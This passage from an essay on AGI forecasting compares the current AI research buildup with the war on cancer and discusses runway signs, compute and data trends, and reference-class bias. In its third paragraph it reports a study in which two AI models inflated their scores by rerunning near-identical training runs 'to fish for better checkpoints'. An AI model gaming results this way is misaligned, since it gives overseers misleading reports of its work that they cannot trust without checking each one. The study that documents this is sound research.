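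Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is consistent with this. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress stayed steady on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools. Developers had not been training models for conditions like those, which suggests that the acceleration was real but concentrated where they had directed their effort.

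*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which AI was asked to do the research. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method made no real improvement.

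Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better one. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the models save. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they stress how fast it has improved. They tested only one invention, and both companies have since released stronger models.

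AI may therefore be speeding up research a good deal without being able to do all of it. The size of the speedup depends on what is measured. According to METR's notes, Anthropic's staff now merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this makes each researcher more than twice as productive, a gain far smaller than the eightfold rise in code. In cancer research, too, the number of papers grew faster than the years of life saved.

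Counting compute has become harder as well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has figures that outsiders lack. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, below the usual public estimates. A forecaster who counted the compute in the largest training runs would therefore have overestimated the effort and missed the main source of progress. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research, because researchers use it to run the experiments that improve the algorithms.

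Even the label "algorithms" may be too narrow, because it leaves out improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about 10^19 operations, far fewer than leading models use, so the proportions may be different for those models. If they are similar, much of the progress came from collecting and filtering text, which seems like work a large budget can speed up.

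### Has AI reached the runway?

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas offer a way to tell when a crash program is worth trying. They argue that each problem has a "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it and work on the parts at the same time. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists had a list of engineering problems. Levin and Maas call this stage a "runway", on which a huge budget can cut a decade or more of work to a few years.

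They list six signs that a field has reached its runway. The comparison below applies them to cancer and AI.

| Sign | Cancer in 1971 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A list of smaller problems that add up to the goal | No; the panel's 103 promising areas did not add up to a cure | Partly; developers know many weaknesses, but not whether the list is complete |
| A known relationship between resources and results | No | Yes for predicting text, much less so for open-ended work |
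| Progress that depends on equipment more than on rare insights | No | Largely, though better methods have mattered a great deal |
| Several approaches that people can try at once | Yes | Yes |
| Fast feedback | No; often years | Yes; hours to months for most experiments |
| Insiders who act as if more money would help | Mixed | Yes |

Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that AI research probably did not yet have a roadmap clear enough for a huge project to greatly shorten the time to AGI, partly because no AI laboratory had even several billion dollars a year. They estimated that a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would cost about $80 billion a year. The $540 billion of private spending that Javorsky cites for 2026 is almost seven times that, although some of it pays for computers that serve customers. By Levin and Maas's test, AI companies now behave as if they have a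 roadmap.

Spending is the least reliable of the six signs, because people also spend heavily when they are wrong. Congress more than tripled the NCI's budget without a roadmap. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on what Levin and Maas consider an early attempt at AGI, with only a primitive understanding of what AGI would take. Scientists' statements about how much more money they could use are more informative. In 1970 the director of the NIH warned that cancer research could not use twice as much money in a single year, whereas AI companies complain of having too little compute.

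Some forecasters think the hardest part may be over. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that further reinforcement learning could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the remaining work is mostly engineering. Owen and Bye's results suggest otherwise, since their models had trouble both inventing new ideas and carrying out known ones.

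For tasks with checkable answers, AI has probably reached the "runway", the stage at which more money can greatly shorten the time to a research goal. Whether AGI as a whole has reached it is an open question, but the field meets far more of the conditions for a runway than cancer research did in 1971. Levin and Maas also allow for a third possibility, in which a single unexpected idea turns existing technology into AGI and no runway ever appears. In that case, a large budget would have helped only by giving more people a chance to find the idea.

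### The trouble with picking one case

People cite the war on cancer in this debate because it disappointed. If a forecaster has no idea how often crash programs succeed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 50% chance of success. Learning that a past program picked at random had failed would lower that chance to 33%. But learning of a failure that somebody went looking for should hardly change it, because there was bound to be at least one to find.

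Optimists make the same mistake in reverse. Levin and Maas name the atomic bomb, the moon landing, the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider and the gravitational-wave detector LIGO as the closest precedents for AGI. Because all five succeeded, they infer that large-scale engineering will probably work for AGI too. They leave out the war on cancer and ITER, an international fusion reactor that is still unfinished, though ITER appears in their cost comparison.

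A fair reference class needs a rule written down before anyone looks at the results. One possible rule would include every research program since 1940 that had a publicly stated goal and at least doubled its real annual spending within five years. That would include the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the war on cancer, and probably many programs that were forgotten because they failed. LIGO and the collider might not qualify, because each was a large machine built on a steady budget.

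For each program, the researcher would then record how many of the six signs were present at the start, the date by which independent experts had expected success, and the date it came. The expected date is needed to estimate the time saved, because counting successes alone would favor programs that chose easy goals. Nobody seems to have assembled such a list for this purpose, and even a good one might include only twenty or thirty programs, few of them much like AI.

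### How a forecaster could adjust

The simplest change to an AGI forecast counted in effort is to assume diminishing returns. If the relationships in Bloom and colleagues' cancer figures held for a tenfold rise in effort, progress would speed up about sevenfold with effort measured by all papers, and 2.5-fold with effort measured by papers on clinical trials. These figures are based on survival rates and come from a different science, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a forecaster who expects ten times the effort to produce ten times the speed should have a reason.

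A forecaster could also set a minimum time. Suppose AGI needs at least three more generations of models, each built on lessons from the last, and each takes four months to train and two to test. AGI would then take at least eighteen months, whatever the budget. For cancer, three successive rounds of five-year trials would have taken fifteen years, which would have ruled out a cure by 1976. A minimum of eighteen months barely affects a forecast for 2036, but it would nearly rule out one for 2027. Forecasts that AI will transform research within a year therefore depend heavily on how many steps remain and how short each can be.

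Forecasts of AGI's effects need a separate minimum time. Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organizations to change more slowly than the technology, much as a new cancer drug takes years to affect the national death rate. Someone could expect AGI in 2028 but most of its effects in the 2030s.

The last option is to put weight on both calendar time and effort, as Davidson did. Doubling the weight on calendar time to 60%, and splitting another 30% equally between researcher-years and compute, would have lowered the 2021 forecast from 8% to about 6%. Keeping the original weights but using a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 would have raised it to about 14%. So a forecaster who is unsure which unit is right can use a mix without much loss, and should spend more time estimating how hard the problem is.

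Mixing the two methods also makes it easier to learn from later events. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a calendar method, which puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 0.3%, and an effort-based method, which puts it at 50%. If AGI arrives by then, almost all the weight should move to the effort-based method. If it doesn't, the weight on that method should fall only from 50% to 33%, so a missed deadline in 2027 would be no more decisive than the missed 1976 deadline for curing cancer.
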